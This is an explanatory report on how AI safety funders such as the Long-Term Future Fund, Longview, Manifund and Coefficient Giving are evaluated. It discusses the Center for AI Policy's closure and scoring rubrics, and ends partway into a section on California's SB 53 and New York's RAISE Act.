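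The Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but Giving What We Can thought it should record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. Townsend thought Longview's processes needed less improvement but didn't conclude from this that its grants were better. The evaluators found "no clear, justifiable reasons" to send the next dollar to one fund rather than the other, and planned to split their own fund's money equally between the two.

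This verdict doesn't show that the two funds were equally good, because evaluators with ten days and partial files would probably have reached it even if one fund had been twice as cost-effective as the other. Giving What We Can also disclosed that it had a conflict of interest. It had started the Longview fund and written its public reports, and it gave up that work partway through the evaluation.

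A funder's files can show whether it considered the obvious objections, consulted qualified people and asked every applicant the same questions. This is worth checking, because a funder that skips these steps will make avoidable mistakes. But a careful memo can rest on a false premise, and a reader without technical knowledge won't notice. It also matters who picks the files. Townsend saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a grant and then declined it, and so could learn little about any good projects it had missed. A future evaluator could draw files at random from both the grants and the refusals, and pay an outside expert to check the one premise each decision depended on.

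A reviewer can test a funder's reasoning more thoroughly when it includes numbers. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes a check on the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. The evaluators applied assumptions from one of the institute's recent reports to the institute's older analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation's estimated cost-effectiveness rose to about the level of the institute's top recommendation. This was one reason Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute yet.

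The same check would work on an AI safety fund that wrote down its probabilities. If the fund estimates a 5 per cent chance that Congress will pass any AI law by 2028 in one grant memo and a 30 per cent chance in another, it has misjudged at least one of the two grants, and a reviewer could notice this without expertise in AI.

Giving What We Can did not re-evaluate either catastrophic-risk fund in 2024 or 2025. It then put both among its next priorities, but in 2026 both began to close. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different scope. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it approached eight candidates for evaluation in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, but so far the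 only AI safety funds Giving What We Can has evaluated are two that are closing.

### Success stories

Funders more often defend their record with examples. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has cited MATS as a grantee that did not look important when it received $250,000 in 2019. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organisation's early AI safety funding "felt highly speculative at the time".

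MATS's growth is remarkable, but to judge whether Open Philanthropy chose well, a donor would need to know how its other speculative grants from those years turned out, and whether someone else would have given MATS $250,000.

Manifund, which gives experts called regrantors budgets to distribute as they see fit, makes a bolder claim about Timaeus. In August 2023, four regrantors gave the group $143,000 to get started. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, the alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its "stake" would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme has spent in total. It argues that a few successes are enough to show the programme's value, since a hits-based funder expects most grants to fail.

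This is partly right, because if one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, the failures wouldn't matter unless they did harm. But Manifund measures the good by the money that came later. A start-up's shares become more valuable when buyers will pay more for a claim on its future profits, whereas a later grant is money that another funder has decided to spend, and it does good only if the resulting work reduces risk. If Resolution achieves nothing, the $160 million will have been wasted, but Manifund's method would still count Timaeus as a great success.

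It is also unclear how much of the $160 million relates to Timaeus. When Coefficient Giving announced the grant, it called Resolution a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and did not mention Timaeus. Manifund's strongest claim is about timing. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier account that also covers grants that fitted less well, Richardson says Manifund's regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, though not its biggest. Starting a research group several months sooner could be worth a lot if AI is advancing quickly.

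These funders aren't independent judges of one another's choices. MATS counts Timaeus among the organisations its alumni founded, and Ryan Kidd, one of the four regrantors, was a director of MATS at the time. Open Philanthropy, an early funder of MATS, gave Timaeus a grant several months after Manifund did and later, as Coefficient Giving, funded Resolution. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, and the later funders may have had excellent reasons. But people who share a view of what good research looks like will support the same groups even if the view is wrong. MATS, Manifund and Coefficient Giving can also each claim Timaeus as a success, so a donor who adds up their successes will count it three times.

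A funder that chose projects at random could also have success stories like these. If it picked 50 new projects by lot, and one in 20 such projects goes on to raise a large sum, it would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success to write about. The odds have been even better in AI safety lately, because Coefficient Giving has been committing far more each year and many surviving groups have raised more money.

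Manifund has other examples that depend less on later grants. It gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. It also paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, whose organisation later carried out welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model. In these cases, people other than funders found a use for the work. This is better evidence than a bigger budget, though it doesn't show that the grants lowered the chance of catastrophe.

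### Checking every grant in a round

A fairer test covers all the grants from a period, including the forgotten ones. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after the money went out. He searched online for what each grantee had done and graded 23 grants, leaving out five because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Share of the money |
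|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations, and the outcomes of six were unknown. The success rate was therefore between 48 per cent, if all six failed, and 74 per cent, if all six succeeded. Measured by money, it was between about 41 and 76 per cent. Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare significantly better.

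These grades are one person's opinions after a quick search, and many also concern milestones. Sempere graded a $39,000 grant to the video-maker Robert Miles "more successful than expected" because Miles's average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere added that what matters is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which nobody had measured.

The results may not apply to the fund's later work either. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. An outsider repeating Sempere's study on the grants from 2022 and early 2023 would also miss the 52 grantees who asked not to be reported publicly, and who received $1.41 million of roughly $12 million.

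The fund could do a better study than any outsider. It would first have to define success, because projects change. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that set out to check the designs of clinical trials, wrote the software, and then switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. A reviewer who decides afterwards whether that counts as a success can make the fund's record look good or bad. The graders should have no stake in the result and should look for harm as well as success.

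The fund would then need to follow the applicants it refused. Comparing grantees with people who narrowly missed out would show how much difference the money made. To test its judgement, the fund would instead check whether projects it scored highly did better than those it scored lower.

It would be much easier to test whether funders can predict ordinary success than whether they can predict the rare hits that some say justify all their other grants. Suppose 60 per cent of higher-scoring projects produce something that another group uses, against 40 per cent of lower-scoring ones. A study would need about 95 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it counted only outstanding successes, and 5 per cent of higher-scoring projects and 2 per cent of lower-scoring ones achieved them, it would need nearly 600 in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund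 paid out 327 grants in 16 months, so it could have run the first study but not the second.

### Do expert reviewers agree?

Without good data on results, a funder can at least check whether different experts would make the same choices. If they wouldn't, funding depends partly on who reads the proposal.

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants four years after they were made. Each researcher was supposed to use two methods, comparing the grants in pairs and placing them in a hierarchy. Each estimate was a range that the researcher was 90 per cent sure contained the grant's relative value, yet the same researcher's two ranges for a grant often did not overlap. Many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant.

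After an hour of discussion, the researchers' estimates mostly overlapped. This may have been partly because those who knew a grantee shared what they knew, and partly because of social pressure. Overlap was also easy when ranges were wide, and one person's range for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere regards the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests having a separate group make its own estimates for comparison.

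Science funders have studied the question on a much larger scale. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic that is 1 if they give each application identical scores, and about 0 if two reviews of the same application are no more alike than reviews of different ones. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund.

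Some of the lowest figures for reviewer agreement elsewhere are misleading because the studies looked only at strong applications, such as the top 18 per cent, which are hard to tell apart. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports higher agreement, around 0.6, when researchers analysed the full range of applications. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a large European scheme, perhaps partly because most proposals were good and received high scores.

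Reviewers find it easier to agree on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best ones. More expert pairs did not agree more often. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors that might explain disagreement, including experience and expertise, and found that most had small effects. A funder probably can't resolve these disagreements just by hiring more experienced reviewers.

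Science funders can also compare scores with later results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that the scores picked out the top 2 per cent but carried almost no information about the rest of the top fifth. The difficult decisions are in that range, because the agency's cut-off usually falls between the top 10 and 20 per cent.

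Reviewers are relatively consistent at turning down weak applications, which is some reassurance about AI safety funding because that was much of the Long-Term Future Fund's job. Bergal reports that the fund accepted 37 per cent of all applications in 2022 and early 2023, so its cut-off was much lower than a typical science funder's. But Coefficient Giving's choices among strong organisations asking for tens of millions are probably more like the choices on which scientists disagree.

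AI safety grantmakers also talk to applicants, collect references, reshape projects and sometimes know the people well, whereas many scientific reviewers see only a written proposal. This extra information should help, but it could also make grantmakers agree with each other for bad reasons, because they often ask the same few people for references. AI safety also has no accepted measure of success, whereas science has imperfect ones such as citations and patents. Townsend observes that experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

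Funds that already score applications could measure agreement with little extra work by having two managers score a sample before either sees the other's view. They could also draw lots among applications near the cut-off, where the choice may be close to arbitrary anyway. When the Long-Term Future Fund put its weakest approved grants on hold in 2023, it could have chosen which of them to pay this way. It would have spent the same amount, and could now compare the results of two similar groups of projects, one that it funded and one that it didn't.

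## Should funders publish scoring criteria and reasons?

When experts disagree this often about proposals, an applicant that several funders have rejected has good reason to ask why. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, kept asking in 2025 and says it never got a usable answer. CAIP had closed by June, and its director then argued publicly that AI safety funders expect careful explanations from applicants but make their own decisions by intuition.

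### What the funders told CAIP

CAIP lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its model bill would have made developers of the most advanced systems undergo private audits and let a new government office block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The group started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including experienced lobbyists. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. He said three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but he would not name the offices, and none of those bills passed.

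In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and in May Green-Lowe appealed to the public. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. Eight funders and donors had turned it down, and he said none had offered a specific criticism of its work.

He later published or described the replies of five institutions, including Macroscopic Ventures, another large AI safety funder.

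| Funder | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIP's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups. It was good at developing policy, but its political skills were in doubt and its lobbying record was still too weak. |
| Longview Philanthropy | There were more promising projects in AI policy than its donors could fund. |
| Long-Term Future Fund | It had too many applications to give feedback. A manager later worried that CAIP was blurring ordinary AI failures with human extinction. |
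| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One recommender had too little money for all the excellent policy groups. Another had mainly relied on what people in Washington said. |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant. |

Open Philanthropy's reply was more informative than Green-Lowe allowed. The funder told him what CAIP did well and badly, and explained that money for lobbying groups is scarce partly because gifts to them get worse tax treatment. But it didn't give the evidence behind its doubts about CAIP's political skills, so he couldn't correct a mistake or fix the problem. He also complained that the reply touched on at most three of the six criteria that Coefficient Giving had published for governance grants, which the funder said it applied "holistically".

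Other applicants had similar complaints. Apart Research, a safety research group, wished it could have responded to Open Philanthropy's uncertainties about its work. Open Philanthropy negotiated for several weeks with a senior director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, over a communications project, then turned it down without a detailed explanation. An individual donor who was sceptical of CAIP's appeal still thought funders should write down their reasons, since it wouldn't take long and would save applicants more time than it took them.

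Green-Lowe had a stake in this argument because he was raising money for CAIP when he began it and wanted funders to move money from research to groups like his own. He did send the five funders drafts of his criticisms a week before publishing them, and says they corrected some facts but not his main points.

### Who the grantmakers are

Green-Lowe attributes the refusals to researchers liking to fund researchers. He looked up the five funders' staff, mostly on LinkedIn, and found one person who definitely had several years' experience of political advocacy. He counted five close calls as half an advocate and half a researcher each, and ten people with about a year of political experience as 15 per cent of an advocate each. The total was equivalent to five advocates and 19 researchers.

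The weights are arbitrary, but changing them does not change the conclusion. Researchers outnumber advocates by about two to one if all five close calls count as advocates, and by nearly nine to one if all five count as researchers.

It is harder to show that this affected the grants. Green-Lowe estimates that the field employs three governance researchers for every advocate, which roughly matches the balance among grantmakers. But a field that began with research would have many researchers in both groups even if no grantmaker were biased. One grantmaker gave a different explanation, that their fund receives few applications for policy work. Acceptance rates for research and advocacy proposals of similar quality would help settle the question, but the funders haven't published any.

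He also found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview's nuclear programme had someone with a decade's experience at the Carnegie Corporation, and he urged Longview's AI team to learn from that colleague. Formal training may become available. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, describes work on a course in AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot, a training organisation.

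### Does governance research have a theory of change?

Green-Lowe accuses funders of paying for governance papers without explaining who will read them, what those readers will do differently, or why that would prevent a catastrophe. He thinks this keeps funders from learning from experience, because they can count only publications, citations and compliments from other researchers.

He overstates the case a little. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives purposes for its grants, such as finding capable people who want AI to benefit everyone and giving governments better advice on competition between great powers. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, the head of its governance team explains what he sees as the field's main bottlenecks. Allan Dafoe's original case for GovAI held that most of the value lay in expertise and trusted advisers, so it doesn't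 depend on anyone reading a particular paper.

However, these explain why a field should exist, and a funder can't use them to tell a useful paper from a useless one. Green-Lowe's complaint holds for individual papers. A grantmaker who pays for a paper on auditing could at least name the officials who need it and the decision it should inform.

CAIP's theory of change was no easier to test. CAIP expected Congress to act only after a mass movement formed or after a "warning shot", a disaster large enough to change politics but small enough for normal government to continue. It planned to have a bill and good relationships ready when that happened. A donor who supported CAIP in 2024 couldn't have known by 2025 whether this would work, just as GovAI's donors couldn't know whether the important decisions had arrived yet. The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 may have been the kind of event CAIP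 was waiting for, but CAIP had closed a year earlier.

### How a rubric would work

Before CAIP, Green-Lowe spent five years at HomeBase, which ran annual grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants knew the goals, the budget, the timetable and the scoring method in advance. A programme that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and two for helping them to increase their income. When a result couldn't be measured with a number, the rubric divided it into parts, with points for each, and a panel of independent judges decided which parts an applicant had achieved. HomeBase then ranked the applications and published the scores. Most programmes could work out whether they were likely to keep their funding.

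He would let grantmakers overrule a score they think is misleading, as long as they first write down why. The main benefit of a points system is that the funder has to decide what matters before it knows which applicants it likes. Other people can then criticise that decision. One foundation he cites gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He thinks this weighting is wrong, and he can argue against it because the foundation wrote it down.

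Suppose an AI safety funder compares the invented policy institute with a governance research centre by scoring each out of ten on a rubric. The rubric gives 50 per cent of the weight to one of the first two criteria, 30 per cent to the other, and 20 per cent to track record.

| | Policy institute | Research centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone acts on the work | 4 | 7 |
| Effect on the risk if they do | 8 | 4 |
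| Track record | 5 | 7 |
| Total if effect gets half the weight | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Total if chance of action gets half the weight | 5.4 | 6.1 |

The weights decide the winner, so the funder still needs judgement, but an applicant can now see it and object.

A more serious problem is that a rubric adds scores, while the steps in a theory of change multiply. Imagine a third project that everyone would act on, that would have no effect on the risk, and that has an excellent record. It scores 10, 0 and 10, for a total of 7.0 under the second set of weights, which is higher than either of the other two. Adding makes more sense for housing, because an apartment is worth having even if its tenant has no health insurance, whereas persuading officials to do something useless is worth nothing. A funder could instead multiply the first two scores, or turn down any project that scores below a minimum on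 either.

At least one major donor told CAIP's Green-Lowe that it looked at how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, since its laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good if they did. He would have learned more from even rough estimates of both than from a total of 54 out of 100, because he would have known which estimate to dispute.

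### Would applicants chase the points?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocacy groups might book hundreds of pointless ones with staff who had little influence over AI policy.

Green-Lowe replied that a funder could add points for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the rubric came close to what it wanted. He argued that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. He thought few groups would bother to game a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant, especially if the funder could overrule the result.

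The restaurant comparison works because clean kitchens are known to make food safer. Nobody has shown that more meetings, or even better ones, make an AI catastrophe less likely. Awarding points for quality also requires someone to decide which meetings are good, which brings back the judgement that the rubric was meant to limit. A group that will close without the million dollars has a strong reason to study the five pages, and it can now give them to an AI model and ask for a proposal that earns full marks.

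Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to withhold numerical targets for advocacy, but not to withhold the questions a funder will ask. If a funder announces that it will ask what would have happened without the grant, applicants who prepare will have to think about that question, which is what the funder wants.

### Should one fund have one set of criteria?

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that he didn't think any functional fund in the world had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe had examples of foundations that do. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately chooses people "with different principles and perspectives", so it has no universal criteria to publish. Managers who all used the same rubric would miss the same things, and a strange but excellent project might find no one to back it. Similarly, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes*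 that even the AI staff at Open Philanthropy disagreed about which grants cleared the bar and never settled those disagreements by majority vote.

Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could publish their own priorities instead. This seems right, because it would keep the variety while telling applicants what to expect. The fund manager said his principles were already public, but spread across so many forum comments that they would be "kind of a pain to stitch together". Doing so is much harder for applicants, who don't know which manager will read their proposal.

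Donors also set limits unrelated to a project's merits. According to lukeprog, Good Ventures, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, and he said the real shortage was of good projects. A commenter replied that when one funder matters this much, everyone needs to know what it won't support so that others can fill the gap. A rubric doesn't help applicants whose kind of work the donor has already ruled out. Publishing a list of exclusions would take little time, though it might embarrass the donor.

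### Do funders have time to give reasons?

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and its former chair thought it was not set up to handle so many applications. Another of its grantmakers has argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth the time, because a few paragraphs seldom turn a weak project into a strong one and applicants may give a funder's quick opinion more weight than it deserves. When this grantmaker took a proposal seriously but rejected it, the reason was usually that the person didn't seem right for the project, which is awkward to say and easy to get wrong.

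Green-Lowe thinks the larger funders have no such excuse. He estimates that Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and that foundations typically spend 11 to 15 per cent on overheads. A twentieth of those overheads would be about $600,000, enough for about two full-time staff to write and explain rubrics. But Coefficient Giving is short of people more than money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than it planned for. His proposal would still work if the rubric writers came from ordinary foundations and couldn't have filled the grantmaking jobs.

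Giving reasons also needn't take long. In early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received about 90 applications a month and, at its usual rejection rate, would have rejected 57 of them. Writing feedback for twenty minutes on each rejection would have taken 19 hours a month, which is a lot for people with other jobs. Choosing a reason from a short list, such as "outside our scope", "we doubt the work would reduce risk" or "good, but below our current bar", would take about an hour a month.

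An applicant who has gone through a full investigation should get more than that. CAIP, for example, sent Open Philanthropy information over several months. In return, a funder could reasonably take an hour to write down its two or three main doubts, preferably before the final decision, while the applicant can still answer them.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because funders often learn about applicants from people who would stop talking if their comments got back to the applicant. A safety researcher who read CAIP's appeal guessed that the funders knew something they couldn't say in public, and so was reluctant to donate. Green-Lowe answered that he would probably have accepted the decision if a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended, or why its proposals were unrealistic. A funder could often pass on a criticism without naming the critic, although in a field this small the applicant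 may guess who it was.

None of this requires funders to publish their refusals. An advocacy group would find it harder to get meetings if its largest potential donor had publicly said the group lacked political skill. A funder can send its reasons privately and let the applicant decide whether to publish them, as Green-Lowe did.

### Would a rubric have saved CAIP?

It might not have. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's, who agrees that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, came to put more weight on CAIP's own mistakes. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen in spring 2024. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and didn't think CAIP could succeed before superintelligence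 arrived. Green-Lowe thinks funders gave Larsen's departure far too much weight.

Commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal had other theories. One suspected that funders were nervous after critical press coverage, including in Politico, had tied AI safety groups to their donors. Another pointed out that many large funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do, which might make them reluctant to support a group that wanted to slow those companies down. That commenter wasn't confident that this explained CAIP's case, and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP anyway.

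Under a rubric, CAIP would probably have scored low on management and on keeping its leaders. It might also never have started, since four volunteers with no political experience would have scored nothing for track record. The informal judgements that Green-Lowe objected to in 2025 had helped him a year earlier, when donors committed six-figure sums after half an hour's conversation.

His best argument is that knowing in 2023 what results funders expected could have changed his decisions. He says he might have turned the job down because he couldn't achieve those results with the money on offer, or he might have steered CAIP towards them. Either would have been better than spending about $2 million on a group that its funders then let close. A page explaining what funders expected would have served this purpose as well as a points-based scoring table.

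Some groups could change more easily than CAIP. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* attributes that training programme's funding problems mainly to how it presents and organises itself. For example, a donor who wants to support its technical research must also fund its advocacy. If that diagnosis is right, a funder could have solved much of the problem with one sentence of feedback.

### What funders publish now

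It has become easier to find out where AI safety funding goes. Manifund's *Trace*, a database compiled from public sources, covers more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion from over 700 funders, though some of the amounts are estimates. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* summarises what each funder is looking for and what it has funded recently. Either would help an applicant decide where to apply, but a list of grants doesn't show why a funder rejected an application.

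Coefficient Giving has become harder to predict in one respect, because it has closed the open call that its six criteria were for. Hazell (2026) notes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that grantmakers also generate grants themselves. A scoring system for applications doesn't apply to a project that began as the funder's idea, so outsiders would learn more from the funder's reasons for choosing that project over others.

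Manifund goes furthest in giving reasons. It publishes its regrantors' explanations and claims to provide more detail on each grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. When Gavin Leech offered $97,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, he wrote on Manifund that he could confirm one of the film-maker's main claims, that working with AI was more than ten times cheaper than traditional production. Readers can check that claim and ask separately what the film would change. Openness can also help grantees. Manifund thinks early public comments from two experts probably helped Timaeus raise money elsewhere.

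Decisions like these may guide applicants better than a rubric. Someone who has read 20 of a grantmaker's explanations will have a fair idea of what that person values, without the grantmaker having to turn it into a scoring system. According to *Find funding fast*, when grantmaking.ai launched its $1 million round, its first reviewers were three Manifund regrantors. Applicants could therefore look up how they had judged earlier projects.

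That round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Its organisers promised in *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) to make every application, review and decision public, and the round's Manifund page lists offers by project, such as $15,000 for checking mathematical safety research by computer. They had not decided how to handle negative reviews, and were considering showing them only to verified funders because public criticism could hurt people and projects. That would protect applicants from embarrassment, but rejected applicants would know little more than CAIP did unless they could read the criticism of their own projects.

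## How do policy experts and political critics judge these cases?

CAIP closed before Congress passed any of the laws it wanted. Perhaps its lobbyists weren't good enough, or perhaps they were good but ran out of money too soon. People who study political campaigns think funders can rarely tell which by comparing a group's results with its plan.

### Why laws don't follow a plan

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, compared two American campaigns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011. Advocates of health-care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years on research, media work and talks with businesses that might object. Advocates of cap and trade, which would have limited carbon emissions with tradable permits, campaigned for more than a decade and won over many environmental groups and large companies. Health reform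 became law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might be mainly luck.

A political cause can make no progress for decades and then win within months, unlike a reading club, where organizers can expect scores to rise a little each term. Campaigners also face opponents who learn, and a tactic can stop working once it spreads, as flooding Congress with phone calls did when it became common. When a law passes, many groups have worked on it, and each has a reason to claim the credit.

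Milestones are less informative in politics for the same reasons. A win in one state may be a fluke, or it may alert opponents who had not been paying attention. A modest law can also let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, and leave campaigners too tired to ask for more.

### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt advised funders to evaluate organisations rather than individual campaigns. Funders would assess whether a group could spot political changes early, understand its opponents and adapt. To judge this, they would follow the politics closely, read what their grantees write, and learn whom policymakers listen to. Teles and Schmitt also advised funders to back many different groups and judge their combined results over the longest feasible period.

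A funder could apply this to the invented policy institute by asking what its staff did in the week after the Hugging Face hack. If they rewrote their briefing, called the offices that had ignored them in the spring and dropped a clause that no longer made sense, that is evidence of skill even if no bill followed.

In a later interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. He said a group has to have a bullet ready, but whether it fires on a given day is mostly chance. He thought people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success", because a group with a terrible strategy may have succeeded by luck.

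This is good advice for a funder with political experience and several decades to wait. AI safety funders often lack the experience, and many expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Outsiders also can't check a grantmaker's feel for politics. As Teles and Schmitt acknowledged, the grantmaker's sources are unreliable too, because groups competing for money may judge each other too harshly and friends may be too generous. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review offers a partial remedy in a list of nine conditions for comparing campaigns, including effective champions and good timing. The list is meant to aid expert judgement.

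Their argument also applies only to part of a theory of change. Nobody can plan the route to a law, but a group still has to explain what the law would do, because even a very adaptable group could win a reporting rule that prevents no harm.

### Two ways to trace influence afterwards

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, assumes that several causes produced the result. According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, an evaluator defines the question, writes a theory of change that includes other influences, and gathers the existing evidence. The evaluator then drafts an account of what the project contributed, looks for new evidence where the account is weakest, and revises it.

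This takes work. Evaluators used 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies to assess how two forestry research centres had influenced practice in the Congo Basin. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. The method can support a conclusion like that, but it can't show how large the effect was, so it couldn't confirm, for example, that the policy institute had raised the chance of a law passing by 15 percentage points.

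Process tracing examines individual pieces of evidence more closely. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much an investigator learns from finding the evidence or failing to find it. The examples here use the claim that lobbyists caused a governor to weaken a bill.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
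| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | Industry donors held a fundraiser for the governor |
| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim fails | Lobbyists objected before the governor acted |
| Smoking gun | Strong confirmation | Some doubt | An email in which a lobbyist supplied the new wording |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmation, and rival explanations fail | The claim fails | A full record of who asked for each change and why the governor agreed |

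Suppose an investigator starts out 50 per cent confident that lobbying caused the change. A fundraiser was 80 per cent likely if lobbying was the cause and still 60 per cent likely if it wasn't, because governors are always raising money. Learning of the fundraiser raises the investigator's confidence only to 57 per cent. The email had a 30 per cent chance of turning up if lobbying was the cause and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. Finding it would raise the investigator's confidence from 50 per cent to 97 per cent, while searching and not finding it would lower that confidence only to 41 per cent.

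### Who made California's SB 53?

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In California, sponsors usually help to write a bill and organise support for it. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the result of a campaign over several years led by the three sponsors and state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill.

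The sponsors probably made an important contribution, since the legislature's records name them and the campaign continued after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But other people shaped the law too. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report came out in June 2025. Encode AI said in a July press release that new provisions in the bill drew on the experts' recommendations. Wiener's office said in a release on the California State Senate website that the bill turned companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. In September, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED.

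Opponents also shaped the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which may be why the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold a year later.

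That analysis is close to conclusive evidence that the bill's opponents as a whole influenced it, but it doesn't show which company or lobbyist obtained which change. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, asked for records of contacts with industry while the bill was being written. Wiener did not respond, and officials in the legislature declined to release the records, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. Even Anthropic's role is unclear, because it spent $200,000 lobbying on a bill it ended up supporting, and the spending records don't show what it asked for.

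Wiener may instead have narrowed the bill because he feared a second veto. An earlier version had passed the Senate 37–0, so he was probably more worried about the governor's signature than about the votes. The two explanations are compatible, since a senator who fears a veto will pay attention to companies that the governor listens to. In a 2019 addendum, Collier noted that process tracing works better when investigators allow for rival explanations that can both be true.

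A donor to the sponsors should therefore ask about particular provisions as well as the law as a whole. The sponsors might reasonably claim some credit for California having a reporting system at all, but not for an early-warning system, because the version that passed doesn't include one.

### What happened to New York's stronger bill

The RAISE Act, by state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, passed New York's legislature in June 2025. It went further than SB 53 and would have banned the release of models that failed safety tests. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 supported it, so a funder counting signs of support would have thought the campaign was going extremely well.

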